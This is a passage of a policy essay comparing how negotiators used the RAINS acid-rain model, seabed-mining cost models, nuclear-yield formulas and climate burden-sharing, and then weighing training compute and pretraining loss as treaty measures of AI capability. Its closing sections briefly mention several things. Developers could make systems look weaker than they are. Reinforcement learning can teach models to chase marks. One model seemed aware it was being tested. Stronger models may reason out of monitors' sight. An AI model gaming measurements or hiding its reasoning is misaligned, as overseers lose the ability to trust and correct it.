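Delegates could also accept the inputs and targets but object to the emission cuts RAINS calculated for their countries. Spain was in an awkward position in the talks before the 1994 Oslo protocol. It had stayed out of the 1985 agreement, and by the time it joined the effort, richer northern countries had already developed the science, control technology and policies that the negotiations relied on.

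*Use of scientific inputs for environmental policymaking* (Castells and Funtowicz, 1997) draws on Spain's experience to argue that RAINS was not simply neutral. It argues that models help officials who cannot know every subject in depth, but can have consequences that nobody recognises, depending on how officials use them. For example, a model can transfer the cultural and technological patterns of pioneering countries to latecomers. RAINS started from a northern European problem, acid in sensitive soils and lakes, and its cost curves mostly covered equipment that the pioneers were already installing. A latecomer could check all the data about itself and still have had little say in the model's purpose.

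The model's results were not especially harsh on Spain. One early run had required no Spanish cuts, and at Oslo Spain promised to cut only 35% by 2000, compared with Germany's 83%. Spain signed on 14 June 1994 and later ratified, as BOE's *Instrumento de Ratificación del Protocolo al Convenio de 1979 sobre contaminación atmosférica* (1998) records. Castells and Funtowicz's objection is therefore stronger as a point about who framed the problem than as a complaint about how much Spain had to cut.

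They proposed "post-normal science" as a remedy. It is meant for decisions where the facts are uncertain, values conflict and the stakes are high, and it involves those affected in judging the quality of the evidence. Under this approach, a government could help decide from the start which harms and remedies a model includes. That would have been slower, and a model that tried to satisfy every late objection might never have been ready for Oslo.

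Governments bargained more openly over the Gothenburg ceilings. Poland, for example, accepted none of the extra sulphur cut modelled for it. The same pattern followed in a European Union directive that set national ceilings. The Union first fixed an overall target, and some countries negotiated weaker limits than originally proposed. Transport & Environment's *Road transport blamed for failure to meet air quality limits* reported that projected nitrogen oxide emissions were 9% above the sum of the national ceilings but 20% above the Union's target. The ceilings therefore added up to about 10% more than the target, so the Union could have missed it even if every country had complied.

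Sweden, by contrast, volunteered for a nitrogen oxide ceiling of 148 kt, lower than the model's figure for it. By 2008 Kelly and colleagues found that Sweden was heading for 154 kt, about the model's original figure, and would miss its ceiling because it had volunteered for a stricter one.

### Diesel vehicles on the road

The ceilings for nitrogen oxides depended heavily on the Euro standards, the European Union's emission limits for new vehicles. In 1999 the modellers assumed that each new standard would remove a certain share of a vehicle's emissions. Some standards, especially those for diesels, delivered much less. Manufacturers had to meet the limits in an official test cycle, and as IISD notes in its summary of a European Environment Agency report, emissions in real driving often exceeded them. (An AI developer can likewise pass a test without building a system that behaves the same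 way in use.)

This was an honest mistake by the modellers. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted software that recognised the test, but the shortfall was clear years earlier. Kelly and colleagues measured it by running recent traffic data through the emission calculation twice, once with the 1999 assumptions about the Euro standards and once with updated ones. For Irish road transport, the calculation gave 41.6 kt with the old assumptions and 61.4 kt with the new ones. The last column below subtracts the difference from each country's projected total to estimate roughly what would have happened if the standards had worked.

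| Nitrogen oxides in 2010 (kt) | Ceiling | Projected in 2008 | Added by weaker standards | Projection without that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 65 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| Spain | 847 | 1,209 | 169 | 1,040 |
| Sweden | 148 | 154 | 20 | 134 |
| Portugal | 260 | 241 | 33 | 208 |

Sweden would have met its ceiling if the standards had worked as expected. According to a separate Italian calculation, so would Italy. Ireland and Spain would have missed theirs anyway, because their economies and traffic had grown far more than forecast. Portugal could stay within its ceiling despite the error, partly because drivers replaced old cars faster than expected.

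The error was also larger than the 2001 uncertainty analysis had allowed for. Suutari and colleagues put Spain's total nitrogen oxide emissions for 2010 within ±11%, but the weaker-than-expected Euro standards alone added emissions equal to 20% of its ceiling. They had assumed errors of 1.5% to 7.5% in how much pollution each standard would remove. They had also relied on errors in different sectors cancelling out, but the standards removed less pollution than expected from several types of vehicle in every country at once.

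According to preliminary figures from the European Environment Agency, twelve EU members exceeded their nitrogen oxide limits for 2010, including Germany, France and Spain. No member exceeded its sulphur limit between 2010 and 2013. Sulphur dioxide came largely from power stations, where officials could rely on fuel records and scrubbers, while nitrogen oxides came from millions of engines that nobody measured on the road.

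Kelly and colleagues recommended that countries agree in advance on reserve measures to use if a forecast proved too low, and that they compare their progress with the planned path every year. For the next protocol, CONCAWE modelled a case in which the new Euro 6 vehicles also emitted more than expected.

### Adjusting the inventory

The convention's governing body chose a different remedy in 2012. UNECE's *Decision 2012/3* (2012) allows a country that misses its commitment to adjust either the commitment or the emissions counted towards it. The country can do this if it has found a source that nobody counted when governments set the commitment, or if the estimated emissions per unit of activity or the method of calculation has changed significantly. Experts review each application, and the convention's compliance committee normally suspends action against the country in the meantime. UNECE's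 *Decision 2012/4* (2012) records that several governments saw value in using the new rule immediately for their 2010 ceilings.

The rule allowing adjustments has a fair purpose. Governments accepted ceilings that modellers had calculated from one set of assumptions. Without adjustments, a country that improved its measurements could put itself in breach, which would discourage it from measuring its emissions carefully.

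But an adjustment doesn't reduce the pollution that reaches the lakes. If A has a ceiling of 60 kt and better measurements show that it emits 75 kt, it can subtract 15 kt and comply, but the lakes still receive 4.5 kt more than planned. Real adjustments were large too. *Review of adjustment applications* (2021), by the convention's emissions data centre, CEIP, includes a German adjustment of 300.7 kt for road transport in 2011, equal to 28% of Germany's nitrogen oxide ceiling. Belgium, France, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom also had approved adjustments for road transport.

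The reviewers opposed some adjustments. Czechia wanted to adjust its ammonia figures because it had switched from a simple method to a more detailed one. The reviewers replied that it should have used a detailed method for such important sources all along, and recommended that it withdraw the application. In 2017 reviewers also proposed rejecting a Spanish adjustment for ammonia, according to CEIP (2017). But an approved adjustment could later grow a great deal. Denmark's recalculation for ammonia from artificial fertiliser raised its adjustment by 289% for 2010 and 376% for 2018, and the reviewers recommended keeping it because the approved method had not changed.

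CEIP's *Adjustments under the Gothenburg Protocol* explains that countries must still report their unadjusted emissions, so anyone can see how much of a country's compliance comes from the adjustment. Adjustments were meant for extraordinary circumstances, but governments have kept using them. CEIP's *Review of Adjustments 2025* (2025) lists a new application from Finland and five countries relying on earlier approvals.

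### Countries at the edge of the model

RAINS could not assign a useful target to a country it covered poorly or not at all. It included only the European part of Russia, divided into four regions. In one of them, Kola-Karelia, a few smelters produced much of the sulphur, so errors were unlikely to cancel out. Suutari and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in that region's 2010 sulphur emissions at ±34%, compared with ±12% for most of European Russia. The model was therefore weak in a region that mattered to Russia's Nordic neighbours. A binding ceiling could have justified the effort of getting better data, but Russia never accepted one.

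The eastern countries later cut their emissions much less. According to UNECE (2022), the European Union, Britain and their closest trading partners cut sulphur dioxide by 82% and nitrogen oxides by 48% between 2000 and 2019. Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia cut sulphur dioxide by 22% and nitrogen oxides by 1%, and their ammonia emissions rose by 10%. These figures are partly estimates, because some countries' reports had gaps. The two groups differ in many ways besides the model, including money, European Union law and the timing of economic recovery.

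North America is the better test of whether a country needs optimised targets to make deep cuts, because RAINS never calculated any for the United States or Canada. Between 2005 and 2019, the United States cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by 86% and its nitrogen oxide emissions by 57%, more than the European group did over a longer period. Canada cut its sulphur dioxide by 66% and its nitrogen oxides by 29%.

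## What happened when states negotiated from models of other problems?

North America made deep cuts in air pollution only after an attempt to negotiate from shared science had failed. The United States and Canada began joint technical work on acid rain in 1980, three years before researchers started on RAINS, but took more than a decade to reach an agreement. Governments have also used models when bargaining over seabed mining, nuclear tests and climate change, with very mixed results. Comparing these cases helps separate what made RAINS useful from what was peculiar to Europe.

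### Acid lakes in Canada and the United States

In August 1980 the United States and Canada signed a Memorandum of Intent, which committed them to negotiate a treaty on air pollution crossing their border. Scientists from both countries formed working groups to prepare for the talks, with reports due by January 1982. *Acid Deposition* is an insider's account by Riordan, who worked for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took part in the negotiations and co-wrote the report on environmental damage.

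The groups agreed on how much each country emitted, what control equipment cost and how well it worked. They even agreed on how accurately regional models could predict the change in sulphur falling in rain when a distant region cut its emissions. These were most of the steps in the calculation that RAINS later used. The talks broke down over the remaining step, the damage to lakes.

Researchers had found fewer than 180 lakes with an average pH below 5 in the north-eastern United States, and fewer than 100 in Canada. They had mostly looked in places with known problems. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate from these lakes to all the lakes in the region because they thought the soils and geology were similar. The Americans refused because they believed that nearby smelters had acidified many of the known lakes, and that soils varied too much from one district to the next.

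The two sides also disagreed about a safe level of sulphate in rain and snow. The Canadians proposed that a limit of 20 kilograms per hectare a year would protect all but the most sensitive lakes. They had found acid lakes where the level was above 25 to 35 kilograms, and none where it was below 20. The Americans replied that some Scandinavian lakes were acid at 10. They wanted the report to estimate how many lakes would be acid at each level from 10 to 40 kilograms, without naming a safe level.

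Sulphate is one-third sulphur by weight, so the Canadian limit was about 0.7 grams of sulphur per square metre. This was well within the 0.2 to 2 grams that European experts recommended for critical loads, although the Canadian limit did not count sulphur that lands dry. European governments later negotiated from thresholds with similar weaknesses. The American proposal was arguably better science, but it was a list of possible limits, which a government that opposed any cuts could accept without committing itself to one.

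The Reagan administration opposed new cuts, as did members of Congress from Midwestern states with high-sulphur coal, who put the cost at up to $4 billion a year. Riordan concludes that the less the public agrees on what to do, the more scientific certainty a decision requires. If he is right, better lake data alone would probably not have saved the talks in 1982.

### A research programme that missed the vote

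Meanwhile, the United States paid for more research. Congress had created the ten-year National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980, and its annual budget grew from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987. In 1984 NAPAP began a statistical survey of lakes and streams, which provided the evidence the working group had lacked. Its scientists also ran three models of how lakes respond to acid, using data from 145 river catchments.

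NAPAP nevertheless had little influence on the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which required large cuts in sulphur from power stations. In *Policy for science for policy*, Pielke and Betsill (1997) blame NAPAP's managers and overseers for neglecting its original task. One of its ten task groups was supposed to compare policy options and help produce assessments in 1985, 1987 and 1989. After a new director shifted the focus to natural science, NAPAP disbanded the group and stopped funding integrated assessment models.

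The 1985 assessment came out in 1987. Critics praised its science but objected to what the executive summary emphasised and left out. The final report came too late for the debate over the new law. A former head of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, said the administration was in no hurry to publish findings that did not support all of its plans. One congressional staffer called the report "totally irrelevant". Pielke and Betsill think this is overstated, because some of the research proved relevant to other policy questions, but they agree that NAPAP did not reliably produce information lawmakers could use.

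They contrast this with efforts to protect the ozone layer. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to regulate any substance that the agency's head judged likely to damage the ozone layer and so endanger public health or welfare. When the Reagan administration delayed acting, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, and the settlement committed the EPA to support the international talks. Congress had decided in advance what finding would require regulation, so officials could not keep postponing it just by citing remaining uncertainty. Ozone was also an easier problem, because only a few companies made the harmful chemicals and they developed substitutes.

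The United States and Canada finally signed an air quality agreement in 1991, after Congress had already imposed the main American cuts.

### A model of an industry that did not exist

Between 1973 and 1982, governments negotiated a new law of the sea. One of the hardest subjects was how to regulate the mining of nodules, lumps of rock on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Companies would have to pay a new international authority for the right to collect them. Nobody had mined the nodules commercially, so the negotiators did not know how much a company could afford to pay.

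A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. D. Nyhart, published a cost model of a deep-ocean mine in 1978. The model covered every stage from prospecting to processing, so users could enter a proposed payment scheme and see what return an investor would earn. *A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 1984) updated the model. It compared a base case with an optimistic and a pessimistic one, and tested how the results changed with metal prices, costs, delays and treaty terms.

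In the best-known episode, India proposed on behalf of developing countries that companies pay $60 million for each site before mining began. The United States wanted no initial fee. Calculations with the model indicated that the Indian fee, due about five years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible to finance. For an investor who needs a return of 15% a year, $60 million paid five years early is equivalent to about $121 million when the mine opens. But the calculations also indicated that companies could afford some initial fee, although the mining industry had led American officials to believe otherwise. Both governments changed their positions.

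The treaty set an application fee of only $500,000 and a yearly fee of $1 million. Once production began, a company could pay either a charge on its output or a lower charge plus a share of its profits.

Sebenius (1982) argues in *The computer as mediator* that a model can help negotiators abandon an entrenched position because they can say the analysis convinced them, without appearing to give in to an opponent. This works only if the model seems independent and credible.

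The MIT model was a surprising candidate for that role because Americans had built it, and NOAA and the US State Department had helped pay for the 1984 update. *Climate Treaties and Models* (Parson 1994), a paper for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes the model's success to its apparent objectivity and to the fact that non-modellers could try out their own assumptions. Religious groups made it available to delegates away from the conference. In *The Elements of Negotiation Management* (Nyhart and Samarasan 1987), Nyhart himself credits the model with helping to bring consensus. That paper recommends that negotiators build models together, partly because doing so exposes unrealistic private assumptions, but it presents this as a hypothesis rather than a research finding.

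The seabed talks show that a model from a single country does not always arouse suspicion, though Hordijk and Amann believed one would have in the acid rain talks. The seabed delegates did not have to supply secrets about their own countries to run the MIT model, and its results did not show any government harming another, which probably made its origin easier to overlook.

### Why the United States still rejected the treaty

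The United States voted against the treaty in April 1982. Kindt writes in *Deep Seabed Exploitation* that the dispute over nodule mining led it and several other countries to refuse the treaty. The Reagan administration objected to limits on production, to rules that could force companies to share technology, and to how little control Washington would have over the new authority. The MIT team could estimate what production limits and technology sharing would cost a company, but it could not calculate whether American companies should answer to an international body at all.

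Groves (2012) still made that objection in *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, arguing that joining would put American companies at the mercy of an unelected bureaucracy. In 1994 governments adopted a further agreement that, as Jaeckel (2016) explains, weakened several rules on sharing benefits and left the details for later. The agreement won almost universal support for the treaty, but the US Senate has never approved the treaty. Sebenius had warned that models may be irrelevant when negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash.

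The expected industry did not develop on time either. The MIT team's 1982 companion report was called "Toward Deep Ocean Mining in the Nineties", but the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Seabed Mining and the Fracturing of Ocean Governance* still describes commercial-scale mining as speculative. Berman, Owley and Broad (2026) reported in March that governments were still negotiating the regulations. Duke Law (2026) reports that a Canadian company has applied for American permits to mine in international waters, outside the treaty system. The delegates of the 1970s bargained over revenue that had not appeared decades later. The model could help them compare payment schemes if its costs and prices were roughly in proportion, but nobody could check those proportions without a working mine.

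When the seabed authority returned to the subject of payments, it hired MIT again (MIT Materials Systems Laboratory, *Development of an Economic Model*, 2022). MIT compared its model with African, Chinese and German models that existed by then and found their methods similar, although it had no access to the German model and had to rely on a report and written answers (MIT Materials Systems Laboratory, 2022). The inputs were more contentious because each group had its own numbers to defend. According to DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019), the African model's cobalt price was nearly 30% higher than the next highest, apparently because of a recent price spike. The Chinese modellers argued that royalties should not exceed 2%.

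### Measuring Soviet bombs with Nevada's formula

Nuclear testing is the closest case of military rivals calibrating one instrument together. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, meaning the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Each could check the other from abroad with seismometers, because a large explosion sends waves through the Earth. But seismometers record ground motion, so analysts had to convert a magnitude, m, into an explosive yield, Y, in kilotons:

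m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

The values of a and b depend on the rock, and scientists can estimate them only from explosions whose yields they already know. American scientists had data from many such explosions in Nevada but very few near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site. A common fit for Nevada is a = 3.92 and b = 0.81. Later research put the values for Semipalatinsk at about 4.45 and 0.75.

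Suppose the Soviet Union tests a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, at Semipalatinsk. Its magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 ≈ 6.08. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula calculates that log₁₀(Y) = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.67, which gives a yield of about 470 kilotons, or three times the limit.

The difference arises because the upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the seismic signal, while the older, colder rock beneath Semipalatinsk lets more of it through. American officials corrected for this, so their error was smaller than in the example. The dispute was over how large the correction should be. In 1984 President Reagan told Congress that several Soviet tests were a likely violation of the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, and in 1986 the CIA lowered its estimates. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the pattern of Soviet tests was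 consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

The 1974 treaty had required each side, after ratification, to give the other geological data and the yields of some past tests so that both could calibrate their formulas. But the United States delayed ratification, partly because officials doubted that they could verify Soviet yields, and the delay held back data that might have eased those doubts.

### From shared seismograms to shared explosions

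Government seismologists from East and West were already working together in Geneva. The UN-linked disarmament conference there had set up the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976, on a Swedish proposal, to design a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data. The experts were preparing for a possible ban on all nuclear tests, so they concentrated on detecting and locating explosions. They had no mandate to decide whether a country had cheated or whether monitoring was good enough for a treaty.

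This narrow mandate helped the group continue through some of the worst years of the Cold War. In a 1984 trial, the participating countries mainly exchanged figures they had read from their own recordings, such as wave arrival times. In a second trial in 1991, they also exchanged the recordings, so others could repeat the analysis. The group's work became the basis for the monitoring system of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests.

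Settling the dispute over yields required evidence from the test sites. In 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences arranged for American scientists to install seismometers near Semipalatinsk. The instruments showed how well the local rock transmitted seismic waves, but Soviet authorities made the scientists switch them off during nuclear tests.

The two governments went further in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. In August, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. At both sites they lowered a cable into the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the wave indicated the yield. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions from far away. The United States preferred the cable method and the Soviet Union preferred seismology, so each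 could test its method against the other's. They also exchanged yields from past tests, which gave both sides more data points for fitting the formula.

A new verification protocol in 1990 provided for both methods, and the treaty entered into force that December. The experiment had removed a technical objection, but Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had already decided that they wanted arms control agreements. Better calibration could not guarantee further agreements. The US Senate rejected the total test ban in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification of the ban in 2023.

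A similar error is possible with AI. A formula that predicts capability from computing power could be accurate for American systems but inaccurate for Chinese systems trained with different methods. Sharing the formula would not correct the error without reliable measurements of both countries' systems.

### Why models did not divide the climate burden

Climate negotiators made little use of economic models in the early 1990s. Parson found only one substantial example, in which the US delegation cited a model's very high cost estimates to argue against any emission controls.

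Cuts in carbon dioxide were harder to divide among countries than cuts in sulphur. RAINS could justify a deep cut in one country by showing that its sulphur landed on sensitive lakes. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Poland causes as much warming as a tonne from Portugal. A model can still find where cuts are cheapest, but it can't justify asking more of one country because of where its emissions do damage.

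Negotiators therefore had to rely more on a principle of fairness. IIASA's *International Burden Sharing in Greenhouse Gas Reduction* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 1994) compared several such principles. At the time, developed countries produced about 80% of emissions and had about 20% of the world's people. Suppose the world has to halve its emissions from 100 units to 50, and populations stay the same.

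| Rule | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions now | 80 | 20 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 40 | 10 |
| Equal emissions per person | 10 | 40 |

Grubler and Nakicenovic found that choosing between cutting existing emissions and sharing out emission rights changed the results much more than choosing which gases to count or which starting year to use. Developing countries would have to halve their emissions under the first rule but could double them under the second. IIASA's director wrote in the foreword to their study that science could not settle which ethical principle to adopt.

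The cost estimates were also easy to manipulate. According to Parson, changing five inputs by 20% each, which was within the range of uncertainty, could turn a trivially easy target into an impossible one. American modellers had to use the same optimistic growth forecasts as the federal budget, which raised both projected emissions and the cost of controlling them. Economists could justify anything from almost no action to very strict controls by changing the discount rate, which sets how much less future costs and benefits count than present ones.

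A common model was still possible. Researchers at Stanford University compared 14 models and found that about five inputs explained most of the variation. When the models used the same inputs, they gave consistent results. But a model that everyone accepts can still be wrong. In a British dispute over the Sizewell B nuclear power station, supporters and opponents accepted the same economic model, and the opponents moved on to arguing about safety. Coal later became so cheap that the economic case they had all accepted collapsed.

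At Kyoto in 1997 governments settled national targets by bargaining. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country writes its own pledge, so there are no national shares for a model to calculate.

### The Triptych method in Europe

The European Union used a calculation called Triptych to divide its negotiating offer for Kyoto. Researchers at Utrecht University developed the method for the Dutch government, which was about to chair the Union's talks. Two of them, Phylipsen and Blok, describe it in *European experiences with burden sharing in climate change* (2013).

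They divided each country's emissions into three parts that matched the main arguments governments were making for special treatment. Power stations had to meet common standards for renewable energy and for coal and oil use, with nuclear power left to each country. Heavy industry had to become more efficient at the same yearly rate everywhere. For homes, transport and other domestic sectors, emissions per person would converge on a common level in 2030. The year 2010 is halfway between 1990 and 2030, so with steady convergence

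allowance in 2010 = population in 2010 × (1990 emissions per person + 2030 level) / 2

If the common level is 3 tonnes, a country that emitted 6 tonnes per person in 1990 gets 4.5 tonnes in 2010, and one that emitted 2 tonnes gets 2.5. Under the same rule, the richer country has to cut its emissions and the poorer one can increase them. The three parts were added to give a national total, and governments could decide how to meet it.

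The researchers tested the method with the negotiators. At a workshop in Dublin in 1996, delegates placed anonymous stickers on a chart to show which overall target they favoured, and found they could agree on a cut of about 15%. In January 1997 the delegates asked about special circumstances, such as being an island or burning a lot of peat, and the researchers recalculated the shares straight away. The delegates then asked the Dutch to propose how to divide the cut. Ministers agreed to the proposal in March, after bilateral talks and some changes.

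Governments' earlier offers had added up to a cut of only 3% from 1990 levels. The national targets they agreed on added up to 10%, and they left the other 5% for later. The figures are not fully comparable, because the earlier offers covered only carbon dioxide, while the final targets also included methane and nitrous oxide. The higher offer was also easier to promise because it was conditional on similar efforts by other rich countries.

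Phylipsen and Blok report that negotiators distrusted more sophisticated models as black boxes but could follow Triptych. They are judging their own work, but later events support their view that the process mattered. At Kyoto the Union accepted a cut of 8%, and Britain, which chaired the new talks on dividing it, did not use further Triptych calculations. Governments adjusted their shares partly according to who had conceded least before. Policymakers in Canada and China also considered versions of Triptych for dividing national targets between regions, but did not adopt them. Those studies were not part of a negotiation between the regions, and political power largely determined the result.

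### Which conditions carry over

Joint construction helped RAINS, but the seabed model and Triptych influenced talks even though they were not jointly built. With all three models, negotiators could change the assumptions and see the results while still bargaining. That was not enough in the nuclear testing talks, where the disputed numbers depended on secret sites and each side needed measurements from the other's territory. AI seems closer to nuclear testing in this respect.

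The governments in the successful cases also already wanted some kind of agreement. The American and Canadian scientists agreed on more of the technical chain than most negotiators ever do, but that did not help. The set of cases is small, and failures are probably harder to find because unused models left less of a record.

| Case | Who built the model | Who trusted it | What it changed | What it could not change |
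|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAINS | An East-West team at IIASA, with national data | Most European governments | How countries divided the cuts | How much governments were willing to cut overall |
| US–Canada acid rain | Joint working groups; later NAPAP in the United States | Both sides on emissions and costs, but not on lake damage | Later research priorities | American opposition to new controls in the 1980s |
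| Seabed mining | MIT | Developing and industrial countries | Positions on fees and profit sharing | American objections to the seabed authority |
| Nuclear test yields | Each side's seismologists, who then calibrated their methods together | Both governments, after the 1988 experiment | Verification rules for the 150-kiloton limit | Whether governments would accept a total ban |
| Global climate costs | Many separate research groups | Mostly governments that liked the results | Arguments about cost | Which principle of fairness to use |
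| Triptych | Utrecht University, for the Dutch government | EU negotiators in 1997 | The size and division of the EU's offer | The final deal at Kyoto and how the EU later divided it |

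## Which measure of AI capability could both sides accept?

European delegates argued about many of the numbers in RAINS, but not about its unit, the tonne of sulphur. A tonne is the same in Poland and Britain, tonnes from different chimneys add up to a national total, and officials could calculate emissions from fuel records. AI capability has no such unit, so researchers use several stand-ins: the computing power used to train a system, how well it predicts text, the length of task it can complete, its combined score on many tests, and its success at particular dangerous tasks.

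AI developers normally want high scores, but a developer close to a treaty limit would want its system to look weaker than it is. A measure that tracks progress well could therefore fail once a treaty depends on it.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a system, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). There are two common ways to estimate it:

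C ≈ 6 × N × D

C = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a system, can be estimated from the chips used or from the system's size and training data. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. At six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a system with 400 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 14.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The two estimates use different records, so inspectors could check one against the other. Amounts of compute can also be added together, as amounts of sulphur can, whereas two systems that can each do a day-long task do not make one that can do a two-day task.

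The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ban would have covered several models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

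The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. At 40% of capacity, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²².

Better algorithms make such thresholds less effective because developers get more capability from the same number of operations. If methods improve by a factor g each year, a run of C operations t years from now will be worth C × gᵗ of today's operations. With an illustrative g of 3, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would be worth 2.7 × 10²⁵ after three years. After a little over four years, a run of 10²², which needs no approval, would produce a system as capable as one the treaty bans today. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms and lets the parties change the thresholds. But if they lowered the ban threshold to 10²², someone with 16 unmonitored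 chips could exceed it in under three weeks.

This erosion has already affected AI laws in California and New York, which use 10²⁶ FLOP to identify the most advanced models. Most of the Claude models that the American developer Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, often much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's recent disclosures. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

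Counting only the final training run also leaves out experiments and the computing used to generate training data. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting all computing that improves capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, because companies could relabel their activities to escape the limit. Their simplest definition counts everything an AI company does, but would also restrict safety research.

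### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

Language models learn first by predicting the next token in a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. To score the resulting base model, testers show it text it has not seen and record the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, its loss is 0.92 and its perplexity is 2.5. A perplexity of 2.5 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between 2.5 equally likely options. Loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better for both.

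In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) published the company's loss figures on 22 November and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki had called for coordinated limits on AI development in a September essay, but Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, pointed out that the essay gave no numerical trigger. The November post supplied a scale for setting one. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

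overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

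Loss has some advantages for a treaty because it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as most tests do, and developers can measure it before the later training stages that may make a system dangerous. But it does not show which abilities a model has. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

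### Did progress speed up sevenfold?

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, analysed OpenAI's figures two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

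Negotiators would care which rate continues. OpenAI's strongest internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months, compared with about a year and a half at the old rate. It would reach 0.68 in four months, compared with nearly two and a half years.

The speed-up may have an ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous writer gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. If so, the steep line would reflect a company catching up and might soon flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the speed-up was partly an artefact of the measurement, because OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code and newer models train more heavily on code.

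Scores on broad sets of tests did not start rising faster at the same time. METR's tentative explanation, given in a 5 December note and reported by Techkoll, is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and that progress there can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

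### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high marks. Loss is measured before this stage, so it leaves out any gains from it. The table uses OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's internal index of test results, as 机器之心 reports them.

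| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse without making the final product less useful, either by changing how they finish pretraining or by training the model partly on a different objective. Customers do not pay for low loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable.

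Kaplan's remaining worry is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase high marks instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. The evidence is thin, as Kaplan acknowledges, because the largest model also seemed the most aware that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite concern, that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down where people can monitor it.

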